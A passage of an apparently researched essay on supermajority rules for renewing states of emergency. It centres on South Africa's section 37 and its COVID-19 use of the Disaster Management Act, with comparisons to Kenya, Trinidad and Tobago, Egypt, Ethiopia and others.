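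Under the 1997 Act, the President declares an emergency in all or part of the country by a proclamation in the gazette. The proclamation must briefly state the reasons. The President may then make regulations that are "necessary or expedient" to restore peace and order, and may withdraw the declaration at any time. The regulations can impose up to three years in prison. Regulations that provide for detention must give recognised international humanitarian organisations access to the detainees.

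The President may not use the regulations to change the law on the election of members of parliament or on parliament's sittings and powers. This partly makes up for the constitutional table's omission of the right to vote. A president who feared losing a renewal vote could not use regulations to stop the Assembly from meeting or to change how its members are elected.

The Assembly can also strike down individual regulations. It could, for example, end a curfew but keep roadblocks, which Ackerman's single vote on the whole package would not allow. The original Bill of 1997 also let the Assembly disapprove of the declaration itself. The *Portfolio Committee Amendments to State of Emergency Bill* (1997) deleted the word "proclamation" from that clause, so the Assembly can now only recommend that the President end an emergency early.

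The deletion probably makes little practical difference. A majority could disapprove of every regulation and leave the President with a declaration but hardly any powers. The Act also cancels all the regulations as soon as the Assembly resolves not to extend the emergency. But under the Act's wording, a motion to extend that fails with 239 votes in favour does not count as a resolution not to extend, so the regulations would run until the current period expired, unless a majority voted to end them sooner.

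### How two-thirds became 60 per cent

Section 34 of the interim Constitution of the Republic of South Africa (1993) had the same limits of 21 days and three months, but required a flat supermajority of two-thirds of all members for every extension, including the first. That was 267 of 400 votes, so 134 members could end an emergency three weeks after it began by refusing to extend it.

In 1995 the parties seemed content with the two-thirds majority, which the Constitutional Assembly's report listed among the points not in dispute. The Democratic Party called the subsection containing it perhaps the most crucial safeguard in the clause. The PAC wanted shorter periods, with 14 days at first and 60-day extensions, but it also kept the two-thirds majority. Its timetable was close to the one Ackerman later proposed.

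Theme Committee 4's *Draft Bill of Rights*, put before negotiators in October 1995, still required a two-thirds majority and gave the PAC's periods in brackets as an alternative. The Constitutional Assembly's *Draft Report of Discussions* (1995) records that on 10 October a subcommittee agreed to the emergency clause in principle and asked its advisers to tidy the wording.

The final text nevertheless requires a majority of members for the first extension and 60 per cent for later ones. The parties held further talks on the Bill of Rights in February 1996 and prepared for more in March. The Constitutional Assembly adopted a constitution on 8 May, then amended it in October after the Constitutional Court sent it back. The change must have come that year, probably in the talks before May. It is unclear why the drafters made it.

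Under the 1993 rule, a third of the Assembly could have ended the government's emergency powers after 21 days, even during a foreign invasion. Any high flat requirement carries this danger, which is a clear argument for lowering the first threshold. It does not explain why the drafters also lowered the later one, since they could have required 201 votes for the first extension and kept 267 for the rest. South Africa created its escalating requirement by relaxing a stricter flat one, so the 1996 rule is easier to satisfy than the 1993 rule at every vote.

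The list of protected rights also changed. The October 1995 draft would have shielded freedom of religion, the right to form trade unions and the general right of access to the courts from emergency laws, but the final table omits all three. These changes suggest that the negotiators became more willing to leave a future government some discretion in an emergency.

The ANC had the most to gain from the lower thresholds. It held 252 of the 400 seats, so it needed at least 15 votes from other parties for any extension under the interim rule and none under the new one. This does not prove that the ANC wanted the change for that reason, and the other parties did not treat the clause as a reason to reject the constitution. According to the Peace Accords Matrix's *Constitutional Reform*, 421 members voted for the constitution in May 1996 and two voted against.

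### Could one party renew an emergency alone?

Ackerman called section 37 "a genuine breakthrough" and the first supermajoritarian escalator in any constitution. He was encouraged that people who had lived through a long emergency had enacted the idea, which he thought meant far more than a theorist's endorsement. He did not mention that South Africa's previous rule had been stricter.

Ackerman recognized that the South African version was only partial. The threshold rises once, from just over 50 per cent to 60, so the number of members needed to block a renewal falls from 200 to 161 and stays there. Under his schedule it would fall further, to 121 and then 81. He warned that in a country where one party regularly wins large majorities, that party might extend an emergency almost indefinitely on party-line votes, citing the ANC's 266 seats in the 1999 election.

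The results of all seven elections from 1994 to 2024 allow a fuller test. The last three columns show how far the ANC's seat count was above or below each threshold.

| Election | ANC seats | First extension (201) | Later extensions (240) | Any extension under the 1993 rule (267) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1994 | 252 | +51 | +12 | −15 |
| 1999 | 266 | +65 | +26 | −1 |
| 2004 | 279 | +78 | +39 | +12 |
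| 2009 | 264 | +63 | +24 | −3 |
| 2014 | 249 | +48 | +9 | −18 |
| 2019 | 230 | +29 | −10 | −37 |
| 2024 | 159 | −42 | −81 | −108 |

For the first 22 years of the new constitution, Ackerman's warning was right. After each of the first five elections, the ANC had enough seats to renew an emergency every three months without votes from other parties. It would have needed good discipline and attendance, especially after 2014, when ten absences would have left it short. The party could largely count on discipline because South Africans vote for party lists, and under the interim constitution a member who left the party lost their seat. The same rule applies to party members today. A member expelled for defying the leadership over an emergency would also lose their seat, which makes the individual defections Ackerman hoped for much less likely than in the United States.

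The last column shows that under the two-thirds rule, the ANC would have needed votes from other parties after every election except that of 2004. In 1999 it would have needed exactly one. By lowering the threshold from 267 votes to 240, the drafters removed the opposition's veto for most of the period, because the ANC's seat total usually fell between those two numbers.

A further step at 70 per cent, as Ackerman proposed, would have restored it. That step requires 280 votes, one more than the ANC won in its best election. The one-vote margin was unreliable because members could for some years change parties without losing their seats, and defections later took the ANC above 280. The ANC would never have had the 320 votes needed for the 80 per cent step, or the three-quarters majority that Kenya has required for later extensions since 2010.

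In 2019 the ANC fell below 240 seats for the first time. When COVID-19 reached South Africa the next year, the government declared a state of disaster under a different law. Had it declared a state of emergency, the ANC's 230 members could have passed the first extension alone, keeping the emergency in force for almost four months. A second extension would have required at least ten votes from other parties, and more if illness or travel restrictions kept ANC members away. The largest opposition party, the Democratic Alliance, had 84 seats and could have supplied those votes. But the 170 members outside the ANC could also have ended the emergency by all refusing to support the extension.

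After the 2024 election, the ANC could no longer pass even a first extension alone. It formed a coalition whose largest other member was the Democratic Alliance, with 87 seats. Together the two parties had 246 seats, so they could still have passed every renewal on party-line votes. But either party could now block a renewal by withholding its support, unless the other found enough votes elsewhere.

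The Assembly has never voted on an extension under section 37. The law firm Webber Wentzel's *Riots in SA*, written during the unrest of July 2021, notes that South Africa had not had a state of emergency since the apartheid era, and the country appears not to have had one after that. The seat totals therefore show what the ANC could have done, but not how its members or those of other parties would have voted when the threshold rose to 240.

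## Where else must larger majorities approve or renew an emergency?

Kenya, Trinidad and Tobago, and Egypt all require larger majorities for later votes on an emergency than for earlier ones. Ethiopia and Jamaica require the same two-thirds majority each time. Germany requires two-thirds to begin one of its types of emergency, but no further vote to continue it.

### Kenya starts at two-thirds

Article 58 of Kenya's 2010 Constitution, set out in the Kenya Law Reform Commission's *State of emergency*, repeats much of South Africa's section 37 almost word for word but requires larger majorities. A declaration lapses after 14 days unless the National Assembly extends it. The first extension needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, and every later one needs three-quarters. Each extension may last up to two months and must follow a public debate in the Assembly.

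The Assembly has 349 voting members, so the two steps require 233 and 262 votes, and 117 members can block the first and 88 the second. Just over a third of the Assembly can end an emergency two weeks after it begins, when Ackerman would require only a simple majority. His schedule first exceeds Kenya's opening threshold at the second renewal, about four months in. Kenya has therefore given up much of the benefit of an easy first vote.

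Article 58 is looser than the South African clause in other respects. A declaration must be necessary "to meet the circumstances for which the emergency is declared", whereas South Africa's must be necessary to restore peace and order, so an epidemic would qualify more easily in Kenya. Article 58 still gives the vote on extensions to the Assembly alone, but a bill that KEPSA, Kenya's private-sector alliance, has published would have also required the support of two-thirds of the county delegations in the Senate for a first extension and three-quarters for later ones. Of the 47 delegations, 16 could have blocked a first extension and 12 a later one, however few people their counties contained.

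Kenya appears never to have declared an emergency under article 58. The past emergencies mentioned in *Kenyan president has authority to declare a state of emergency under constitution* (Oki, 2024) were the Mau Mau uprising of the 1950s and unrest after independence. For COVID-19, the government imposed a night curfew under the Public Order Act and made most of its other rules under the Public Health Act. When protesters broke into parliament in June 2024, it sent soldiers to support the police but did not declare an emergency, though Oki pointed out the next day that the president could use article 58. The need for 233 votes may have deterred the government from declaring an emergency, but in both crises it could do most of what it wanted without declaring one.

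### Trinidad and Tobago stops at the threshold

In Trinidad and Tobago, a presidential proclamation of emergency lasts 15 days. The House of Representatives can then extend it by a simple majority for up to three months at a time and six months in total, according to a motion before the Parliament of Trinidad and Tobago (2026). After that, each extension needs three-fifths of all members in both the House and the Senate, as Samaroo (2026) explains in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian.

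Trinidad and Tobago's government declared an emergency over violent crime on 18 July 2025 and ended it on 31 January 2026. It declared another on 3 March, which the House extended by 26 votes to 12, according to AP's *Trinidad and Tobago extends state of emergency for 3 months over crime* (2026). After another extension in June, the second emergency ended on 17 September. Each emergency lasted fifteen days plus six months, the longest a simple majority could sustain it, and ended when the government would have needed a three-fifths majority to continue.

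The obstacle was almost certainly the Senate. The governing party had 26 of the 41 elected seats in the House, enough for three-fifths. But the prime minister chooses only 16 of the 31 senators, while the opposition leader chooses six and the president nine independents. Three-fifths of the Senate is 19 votes, so the government would have needed at least three senators it had not chosen.

Trinidad and Tobago's government turned to ordinary legislation instead of extending the emergency. Santos (2026) reported in *Trinidad's State of Emergency Expires in Days*, five days before the September expiry, that the government had announced no extension but was bringing back a bill on zones of special operations. The day after the emergency ended, it moved the Special Operations Bill, which gives the security services enhanced powers (Jamaica Observer, *T&T Gov’t defends constitutionality of new crime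 legislation*, 2026). The Senate split evenly, and its president passed the bill with his casting vote (Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, *Special Operations Bill passed after Senate deadlock*, 2026). An extension would have failed with the same split.

The dates are good evidence that the three-fifths rule affected when the government ended its emergencies, but much weaker evidence that it protected anyone for long, since the country spent only a month under ordinary law before the second emergency began. In June 2026 the chairman of the main opposition party warned that the government could restart the process repeatedly, a criticism the prime minister dismissed. Restarting is tempting when the emergency is a response to violent crime. The criminologist Randy Seepersad told Samaroo that such crime tends to fall during emergencies and rise again afterwards, so a government can nearly always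 find a reason for another one.

### Egypt passes the higher threshold

Egypt requires a larger majority to extend an emergency than to approve one, and it limits the number of extensions. Under article 154 of its constitution, which ICT Policy Africa reproduces, a majority of members of the House of Representatives must approve a declaration of up to three months. The House can extend it once, for the same period, by a two-thirds majority. The president cannot dissolve the House during an emergency, a protection that Ackerman also recommended.

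Under the constitution, then, an Egyptian emergency ends after six months, but the one President Abdel Fattah el-Sisi declared in April 2017, after two church bombings killed 47 people, lasted until October 2021. When the single extension ran out in October 2017, he issued a new declaration. A constitutional lawyer quoted in Asharq Al-Awsat's *Egypt Extends State of Emergency for Three Months* defended this as a new emergency, which the constitution permits. The human rights organisation CIHRS, in *Egypt new amendments ratified by president entrench permanent state of emergency*, called the repeated renewals a flagrant violation of article 154.

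The wording of article 154 supports the lawyer's reading, because it sets no waiting period between emergencies. But a limit of one extension has little purpose if the president can declare a new emergency the next day. The two-thirds requirement was not much of an obstacle either. Ahram Online reported that more than two-thirds of members voted in favour at one of the later votes.

### Ethiopia's disputed count

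Ethiopia requires the same two-thirds majority to approve an emergency and to renew it. According to the Ethiopian Embassy in the UK's *Miscellaneous Provisions*, Article 93 of the constitution lets the House of Peoples' Representatives approve an emergency for up to six months and renew it for up to four months at a time. The board that inspects the treatment of detainees, which Ackerman admired, must give the House its views before a renewal.

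Ethiopia's government declared an emergency in October 2016 in response to a year of protests by the Oromo and Amhara, the country's two largest ethnic groups (Allo 2017, *Protests, Terrorism, and Development*). The House renewed it in March 2017, and it ended that August. The government declared another on 16 February 2018, the day after Prime Minister Hailemariam Desalegn resigned, and the House voted on it on 2 March.

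The speaker, Abadula Gemeda, announced 346 votes in favour, 88 against and seven abstentions. He said the House had 539 serving members and two-thirds of them was 339, as Addis Standard's *Did Ethiopian Parliament Rig the State of Emergency vote?* (2018) shows from a video of the sitting. But two-thirds of 539 is 359.33, so a two-thirds majority of all members would need 360 votes. State media reported 395 votes in favour, and the Ethiopian Embassy in Belgium's *Ethiopian parliament approves State of Emergency* (2018) repeats that figure as the official result.

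| Count | For | Against | Abstained | Total | Two-thirds of all 539 members (360) | Two-thirds of those taking part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Announced in the chamber | 346 | 88 | 7 | 441 | Fails by 14 | Passes (294 needed) |
| Official result | 395 | 88 | 7 | 490 | Passes by 35 | Passes (327 needed) |

The opposition politician Beyene Petros told Reuters (2018) that the result was "nothing less than rigging". The American congressman Dana Rohrabacher also insisted the vote had failed, according to Africanews' *Ethiopia state of emergency vote failed US congressman insists* (2018). The speaker apologised on television for "my mathematical error" and said 490 members had attended. Abera (2018), in *House speaker Abadula Gemeda apologizes for erring vote counting*, notes that a clip from another broadcaster supported that figure.

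The arithmetic also gives the speaker some support. If 490 of 539 members attended, 49 were absent, which is also the difference between 395 and 346. Someone who calculated the votes in favour by subtraction, and subtracted the absent members twice, would have got 346. This is a guess, not an explanation officials offered, but it makes an honest mistake more plausible than it first looks.

The law was also unclear. Weldesenbet (2018), in *On the State of Emergency Voting Rule*, argued that the decree passed on either count because the required two-thirds is of members present and voting. Under article 59 of the constitution, the House decides by the votes of those present unless another article expressly provides otherwise. He reasoned that article 93 changes the size of the majority but does not expressly change which members are counted. The Amharic text, which prevails over the English,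 refers only to the House, not its members, and a 2005 House regulation specifies members present and voting. This is a good legal argument, but the speaker himself had calculated the two-thirds from all 539 members. Kenya's constitution avoids the dispute by specifying "all the members".

The size of the dissent is more surprising than the dispute over the count, because the ruling coalition and its allies had won every seat in the 2015 election. Abera reports that most of the members who opposed the decree or stayed away came from Oromia, the centre of the protests. If the rule counts all members, 180 could block an emergency. Even on the official figures, 144 did not vote for the decree, 36 short of that number. Under a simple majority rule, it would have passed comfortably on either count.

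The House has approved emergencies since then, including one in August 2023 over fighting in the Amhara region, as Africanews' *Ethiopian MPs approve state of emergency in Amhara region* (2023) reports.

### Jamaica and Minnesota

Jamaica's constitution requires two-thirds of both houses to extend a 14-day proclamation. The opposition leader chooses eight of the 21 senators, so even after a landslide a government needs at least one opposition senator to reach the required 14. According to *SoE extension*, an opinion column in the Trinidad and Tobago Guardian, Jamaican governments that lacked those votes issued one 14-day proclamation after another, and the courts held this unconstitutional. The column contrasts this with Trinidad and Tobago, where the government had always gone to parliament for its extensions. However, that government had not yet needed anyone else's votes. Hungary also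 requires two-thirds majorities for some emergencies.

Republican legislators in the US state of Minnesota proposed a flat supermajority requirement in January 2025. Under existing law, the governor can declare a peacetime emergency for five days, and the Executive Council, a group of statewide elected officials that includes the governor, can extend it to 30 days. After that, it continues unless both houses vote to end it. During COVID-19, the Republican-led Senate voted repeatedly to end the governor's emergency, but the Democratic-led House did not, and it lasted more than 15 months.

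The Minnesota House of Representatives' *H. F. No. 21* (2025) would have reversed this. An emergency would end after 14 days unless the governor asked for an extension and three-fifths of each house approved it, and any further extension would also need three-fifths. The bill requires a "three-fifths majority vote of each house" but does not say whether this means three-fifths of all members, the question that caused trouble in Ethiopia. If it does, an extension would need 81 of 134 representatives and 41 of 67 senators, so 54 representatives or 27 senators could end an emergency by refusing to extend it. The bill also sets no maximum length for an extension, so a legislature could approve a year-long extension and avoid later votes.

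The House gave the bill a first reading on 22 January and sent it to committee. Two days later the state's Supreme Court ruled that the House needed 68 members present to do business. The ruling cancelled the House's proceedings up to then, including the bill's referral. Neither this bill nor a similar one in the Senate, SF 1216, appears to have become law.

### A larger majority only to declare

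Germany's Basic Law requires a supermajority to begin a state of defence, the regime for an armed attack. The Bundestag must approve it by two-thirds of the votes cast, including a majority of all members, and the Bundesrat, which represents the state governments, must consent. The state of defence has no expiry date, so there is no renewal vote. It continues until the conditions for it no longer hold and parliament ends it, which parliament can do by ordinary majorities.

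Requiring a larger majority only for the initial declaration protects against a hasty decision but does little to help end an emergency. A government that wins broad support in the week of an attack never has to win it again, and its opponents need a majority to end the emergency. Germany has never declared a state of defence, so its rule, like Kenya's, is untested.

### How common are these rules?

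The economists Bjørnskov and Voigt (2024) report in *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* that about 90 per cent of countries have constitutions with emergency provisions. In 2017, 56 per cent of these constitutions required someone other than the person declaring an emergency to approve it, up from 44 per cent in 1950. Bjørnskov and Voigt also compare how much power governments gain, using an Indicator of Emergency Powers that combines six elements of the provisions.

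In 2017, 35.9 per cent of constitutions limited an emergency to a set period and required the legislature's consent to extend it, up from just under 19 per cent in 1979. An escalating majority requirement needs both features, so nearly two-thirds of constitutions could not have had one in 2017.

Bjørnskov and Voigt write that a comparison should ideally take the required majorities into account, but their figures do not separate simple majorities from larger ones. Horváth's *Emergency Regimes in the European Constitutions* (2025) does not separate them either. Of the 40 constitutions it examined, two did not mention emergencies, eleven mentioned them only vaguely, and only six had the most detailed kind of provisions, which cover matters such as duration and the conditions for extension. Both studies leave out ordinary statutes, so they would miss an escalating majority requirement in a framework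 statute.

Escalating requirements are therefore probably rare, though nobody seems to have counted them. The four in the table below would make up well under a tenth of the constitutions that require the legislature's consent to extend an emergency.

| Country or state | Type | First vote | Later votes | Longest single extension | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | Escalator | Majority of all members | 60 per cent of all members | Three months | None |
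| Kenya | Escalator | Two-thirds of all members | Three-quarters of all members | Two months | Apparently none |
| Trinidad and Tobago | Escalator | Simple majority of the House, for up to six months in total | Three-fifths of all members of both houses | Three months | Two emergencies in 2025–26, both ended when three-fifths would have applied |
| Egypt | Escalator | Majority of members | Two-thirds, once only | Three months | April 2017 to October 2021, through repeated declarations |
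| Ethiopia | Flat | Two-thirds | Two-thirds | Four months | Emergencies declared in 2016, 2018 and 2023, among others |
| Jamaica | Flat | Two-thirds of both houses | Two-thirds of both houses | Three months | Governments also used repeated 14-day proclamations |
| Minnesota (HF 21) | Flat | Three-fifths of each house | Three-fifths of each house | No limit | Apparently not enacted |
| Germany (state of defence) | Declaration only | Two-thirds of votes cast, including a majority of all members | None | No expiry | None |

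## Why did South Africa not declare a state of emergency for COVID-19?

South Africa dealt with COVID-19 under the Disaster Management Act of 2002, an ordinary law that lets a minister declare a state of disaster, make regulations and extend her own powers every month without a vote in parliament. Defenders say the Act suited a pandemic and left the Bill of Rights in force. Critics say it gave the government the effects of a state of emergency without the votes that section 37 of the Constitution requires. Both descriptions are accurate, so it is hard to tell why the government chose the Act.

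### Two years of monthly extensions

South Africa recorded its first case on 5 March 2020. Ten days later Nkosazana Dlamini Zuma, the minister responsible for local government, declared a national state of disaster, citing "the need to augment the existing measures" in the Department of Cooperative Governance's *Declaration of a National State of Disaster* (2020). The first restrictions were mild, such as a ban on gatherings of more than 100 people. According to the North Gauteng High Court's judgment in *Freedom Front Plus v President of the Republic of South Africa* (2020), President Cyril Ramaphosa announced a lockdown on 23 March, and it began at midnight on 26 March. Apart from key workers, people could leave home only in strictly controlled circumstances, most businesses had to close, and soldiers helped the police to enforce the rules.

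The lockdown was due to last 21 days, but the government extended it to 30 April and then introduced five alert levels. Level 4, which began on 1 May, imposed a curfew from 8 p.m. to 6 a.m. and allowed people to exercise outdoors only between 6 and 9 a.m.

The state of disaster ended on 4 April 2022, according to *Disaster Management* (Bodasing, 2026), a report for the Legal Resources Centre, a South African human rights organisation. It had lasted 750 days. Under section 27 of the Act, a state of disaster lapses after three months, but the minister may extend it one month at a time by notice in the official gazette. The minister would have needed at least 22 extensions to cover the whole period.

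A state of emergency of the same length would have required at least eight votes in the National Assembly. If the President had declared one on 15 March 2020, and the Assembly had always extended it for the full three months, the first vote would have fallen on 5 April 2020 and the last on 5 January 2022. The ANC could have won the first vote alone, but it would have needed votes from other parties for every extension from 5 July 2020.

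### What each law allows

The Act defines a disaster as an event that causes or threatens death, disease, damage or serious disruption, on a scale too large for the people affected to cope with using only their own resources. The minister can declare a national state of disaster only after the head of the National Disaster Management Centre has classified the disaster as national. Existing laws and contingency plans must also be inadequate, unless other special circumstances justify the declaration.

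The minister can then make regulations on evacuations, the movement of people and goods, the use of buildings, the sale of alcohol and any other steps necessary to contain the disaster. She can make it a crime to break these regulations.

| | State of disaster | State of emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Who declares it | The minister | The President |
| Main condition | Existing laws and plans are inadequate, or there are special circumstances | A threat to the life of the nation, and a need to restore peace and order |
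| First period | Three months | 21 days |
| Who extends it | The minister, by notice | The National Assembly, after a public debate |
| Length of each extension | One month | Up to three months |
| Votes needed to extend it | None | 201 the first time, 240 after that |
| Can the Assembly cancel regulations? | Not under the Act | Yes |
| Effect on rights | The government may limit rights if this is reasonable and justifiable in a democratic society | The government may also depart from most rights as far as the emergency strictly requires |
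| Review by courts | Yes, under their ordinary powers | Yes, under section 37 |

The two regimes treat rights differently. Suppose someone challenges a curfew in court. In a state of disaster, the government has to show that the curfew is a reasonable and justifiable limit on freedom of movement, the same test that applies to any other law. In a state of emergency, a curfew that failed this test could still be lawful if the government showed that the emergency strictly required it. Section 37 requires votes in parliament partly because a state of emergency gives the government this extra defence.

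The government cannot use both a state of emergency and the Disaster Management Act for the same disaster, because once the President declares a state of emergency for it, the Act stops applying.

### Was a pandemic the wrong kind of crisis for section 37?

On 26 May 2021, Mmaphaka Tau, then head of the disaster centre, explained the government's position to a parliamentary committee on Dlamini Zuma's behalf. According to the Parliamentary Monitoring Group's *Disaster Management Amendment Bill* (2021), he argued that the Disaster Management Act was for hazards unrelated to security, such as cyclones and COVID-19, while the State of Emergency Act of 1997 was for security matters. He said the 1997 Act still covered natural disasters only because it was the older law, and he expected a future revision to remove them.

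That last point does little to support his argument, because the Constitution itself lists natural disasters among the possible grounds for a state of emergency. Parliament could not remove that ground by amending the 1997 Act.

The government has a stronger argument based on the condition about peace and order, and this argument prevailed in the Freedom Front Plus case. The Freedom Front Plus, a small opposition party, had supported the state of disaster in March 2020 but hoped it would last no more than 21 days. It went to court in late May, after Ramaphosa announced that many of the restrictions would continue. The party argued that the Act was unconstitutional because it lacked the safeguards of section 37, and that the government should have declared a state of emergency instead.

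Three judges rejected both arguments in July 2020. They held that the government had no constitutional duty to declare a state of emergency. They added that declaring one would have been "obviously irrational and illegal", because nobody in the case had suggested that COVID-19 threatened the life of the nation or that the country needed to restore peace and order.

The court clearly held that the government did not have to use section 37. Its remark that the government could not have done so carries less weight, because neither side had argued otherwise. Ramaphosa had warned on 23 March of "a human catastrophe of enormous proportions", and the government could have used that to argue for a state of emergency if it had wanted one. The condition about peace and order would have been much harder to meet, because most people were staying at home as instructed.

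The government's defenders also pointed out that the disaster law kept people's rights enforceable. Cliffe Dekker Hofmeyr, a law firm, made this point in *Constitutional Court dismisses application*, written after the country's highest court had turned down an early challenge to the declaration. The firm explained that the government could limit rights in a state of disaster but could not suspend them. Several later cases tested this protection:

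- In *De Beer*, a High Court judge declared many of the lockdown regulations irrational and invalid in June 2020. The Supreme Court of Appeal overturned his order the following year.
- In *Esau*, the Supreme Court of Appeal struck down the limits on outdoor exercise and a ban on selling hot cooked food in shops. It found it arbitrary to distinguish "between a hot piece of chicken and a cold piece of chicken".
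- In *British American Tobacco*, which concerned a ban on tobacco sales, the same court held that the minister may use her powers only as far as is objectively necessary. Her own belief that a measure is necessary is not enough.

These cases show that the minister's powers had limits, but the courts enforced them late. The exercise and hot food rules date from April and May 2020, and the appeal court ruled on them in 2021. It decided the tobacco case in June 2022, after the state of disaster had ended. The core of the lockdown also survived, so the government could keep most of the population at home under the ordinary test for limiting rights, without needing the extra defence that a state of emergency would have given it.

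### Did the government want to avoid a vote?

When the committee's chair, Faith Muthambi of the ANC, asked how the strictest lockdown had differed from a state of emergency, Tau, a government official, replied that the two were equally restrictive. In a 2022 thesis at the University of Cape Town, Nchodu compared the curfews to those of the apartheid emergencies and noted that both governments had used soldiers and criminal penalties to enforce their rules. Staunton and colleagues reported that the authorities moved thousands of people out of crowded informal settlements to slow the spread of the virus. Some residents resisted because the move reminded them of the forced removals from District Six, an area of Cape Town that the apartheid government had reserved for white people.

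Tau opposed giving the Assembly a vote on extensions. He said a vote would slow the response, and parliament might be in recess or unable to gather during an epidemic. Pieter Groenewald, the leader of the Freedom Front Plus, replied that section 37 already prevents the delay by letting the President act for 21 days before any vote. Groenewald was right, and the argument from speed is even weaker for later extensions. Before the twentieth extension, the government had known for a month that the previous one would expire. The risk that parliament cannot meet is more serious, but its committees were already meeting online in May 2020.

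Another explanation is that South Africans associate the term "state of emergency" with apartheid. The chief executive of the South African Human Rights Commission, a public watchdog, said that the restrictions were akin to those of a state of emergency, but that there was reluctance to call it one because of this association. Even Groenewald told the committee that choosing a state of disaster had prevented any association with the 1980s. The ANC-led government had an obvious reason to avoid the term, since the police had detained many ANC members in those years.

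Tau also mentioned a legal opinion on whether to use the disaster law or the State of Emergency Act, and offered to share it with the committee, subject to protocol. So the government had considered both routes, and the opinion would be better evidence of the government's reasons than anything its officials or critics have said in public.

The timing suggests that fear of losing a vote was not the main reason at the start. When Dlamini Zuma declared the state of disaster, the planned restrictions were too mild to justify a state of emergency. Even when the lockdown began, the ANC had enough seats to win the first extension, and at least one of the parties that later sued the government supported it at the time. The wish to avoid votes better explains what happened next. From July 2020, a state of emergency would have needed other parties' support, and the government later opposed any proposal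 to let the Assembly decide on extensions.

Whatever its motive, the government could do nearly everything it wanted under the disaster law. So South Africa did not meet Ackerman's condition of operational primacy, which requires other laws to give the executive significantly less power than the emergency regime does.

### The Democratic Alliance's challenge

The Democratic Alliance (DA), then the official opposition, took a different approach from the Freedom Front Plus. It accepted that a minister needs broad powers in a disaster, but objected that section 27 gave the minister these powers without letting the Assembly overrule her. The DA wanted judges to add a clause to the Act, modelled on the 1997 emergency law, that would let the Assembly cancel a declaration, an extension or a regulation by resolution. It did not ask them to rule that the government should have declared a state of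 emergency.

The High Court ruled against the Democratic Alliance by two judges to one in March 2021, and the Supreme Court of Appeal did so by four to one in April 2024. The Constitutional Court dismissed the party's final appeal by six to three in *Democratic Alliance v Minister of Co-operative Governance and Traditional Affairs and Others* (2026), decided on 27 February 2026, nearly four years after the state of disaster had ended.

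Much of the argument was about what parliament had done in 2020. Parliament's lawyers listed briefings that ministers and officials from more than a dozen departments had given to committees between April and June. Dlamini Zuma, for example, met the committee on local government on 21 April to discuss the consequences of the regulations, and sent it written answers two days later. The DA did not deny that these meetings had taken place, but replied that the Act did not require them and that the minister's view would prevail whenever she and the Assembly disagreed.

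Justice Leona Theron, writing for the majority, held that the Constitution never requires parliament to keep a veto over regulations. Parliament may create one by statute, and where the Constitution requires a vote, as it does for extending a state of emergency, it does so expressly. She pointed out that the Assembly's veto over emergency regulations comes from the 1997 Act, not section 37, so the DA was asking for more control over a state of disaster than the Constitution requires in a state of emergency. Many other laws, on subjects such as health, immigration and transport, also let ministers make regulations affecting people's rights. She worried that if this Act was invalid without a veto, it would be hard to say which of those laws were valid.

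Justice Zukisa Tshiqi wrote for the minority that a state of disaster could restrict rights as severely as a state of emergency, so it needed comparable safeguards despite its different legal label. She thought neither committee meetings nor the courts were enough. Committee members' disagreement with the minister had no consequences. Courts are slow and expensive and can only decide whether a measure is lawful, while a legislature can also reject a lawful measure because it is unwise. She noted that the parliaments of Australia, Zambia and Kenya can annul regulations. She would have given South Africa's parliament 24 months to fix the Act and let it veto regulations and extensions in the meantime.

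Theron is more convincing about what the Constitution requires, since its text makes a veto over regulations optional. Tshiqi makes the stronger case about what a good disaster law would contain. Theron did not really dispute that case, writing that the court did not have to decide whether a veto was desirable.

None of the nine judges, not even Tshiqi, accepted the DA's argument that a state of disaster was in fact a state of emergency. In the court below, the dissenting judge, Tati Makgoka, would have upheld the appeal on that ground. Together with the Freedom Front Plus ruling, the 2026 judgment leaves little doubt that a South African government may respond to a pandemic without using section 37, as long as each restriction passes the ordinary test for limiting rights.

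The DA's remedy would also have been much weaker than an escalating supermajority requirement. Its clause would have let a state of disaster continue unless a majority of the Assembly voted to end it. The ANC had a majority and could have defeated every motion to end it, whereas it could not have kept extending a state of emergency alone.

### Later states of disaster

The government declared another state of disaster only two weeks after the COVID-19 one ended. Floods had killed more than 450 people in KwaZulu-Natal, a province on the east coast. The Department of Co-operative Governance's *Declaration of a National State of Disaster* (2022), dated 18 April, covered severe weather there and in other provinces. On 18 July, the minister extended it to 18 August by a notice in the gazette. A vote of the Assembly would probably have been a formality in such cases, because the measures mainly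 concerned relief and repairs.

The use of the Act in the 2023 electricity crisis was more controversial. South Africa's power stations could not meet demand, and the country had been having scheduled power cuts. On 9 February the disaster centre classified the shortage as a national disaster, and the government declared a state of disaster. It issued regulations on 27 February and, according to the list of notices on Acts Online, ended the state of disaster on 5 April. The initial three months had not yet passed, so the minister never had to extend it. Tshiqi noted that the regulations did not affect rights such as freedom of movement.

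The electricity case shows how broad the definition of a disaster is. A power shortage that had built up over years could hardly have passed the test for a state of emergency, but it qualified as a disaster because the definition covers both "progressive" and sudden events, whether natural or caused by people. In 2025, after pressure from campaigners, the government also classified gender-based violence as a national disaster. This classification gives national government the main responsibility for the response, but the minister must also declare a state of disaster before issuing regulations like those of 2020.

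### The attempt to copy section 37 into the Act

In October 2020 Groenewald published a Bill that would have applied South Africa's escalating majority requirement to states of disaster. The Government Gazette's *Disaster Management Amendment Bill* (2020) would have applied section 37's time limits, majorities and public debates to a national state of disaster, and allowed the Assembly to cancel individual regulations. Provincial legislatures and municipal councils would have needed the same majorities for provincial and local disasters.

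Under the Bill, a government would have gained much less by choosing one regime over the other. The Bill would also have required a 60 per cent majority to continue flood relief beyond the fourth month, which seems excessive. A law could reserve the higher threshold for disasters in which the government confines people to their homes or closes businesses, but the Bill made no such distinction.

The committee on local government rejected the Bill in March 2022. Brink (2022), a DA member of the committee, complained in *ConCourt will now have to check government’s lockdown powers* that the ANC and the Economic Freedom Fighters (EFF), a left-wing opposition party, had voted it down although most public comments favoured reform. According to a statement from the Parliament of South Africa (2022), the majority thought that a legislature would violate the separation of powers if it decided whether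 to extend a state of disaster, and that existing oversight was sufficient.

The first reason is hard to accept, because section 37 gives the Assembly exactly this role in a state of emergency. The Constitutional Court has since weakened that reason further. Justice Theron was wary of letting parliament take over executive decisions, but she wrote that parliament could add a veto to the Disaster Management Act if it wished.

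On 2 June 2022 the full Assembly refused to take the Bill further, by 182 votes to 78, as the Parliament of South Africa's *Minutes of Proceedings of National Assembly* (2022) record:

| Party | Against the Bill | For the Bill |
|---|---|---|
| ANC | 155 | 0 |
| EFF | 25 | 0 |
| Good | 2 | 0 |
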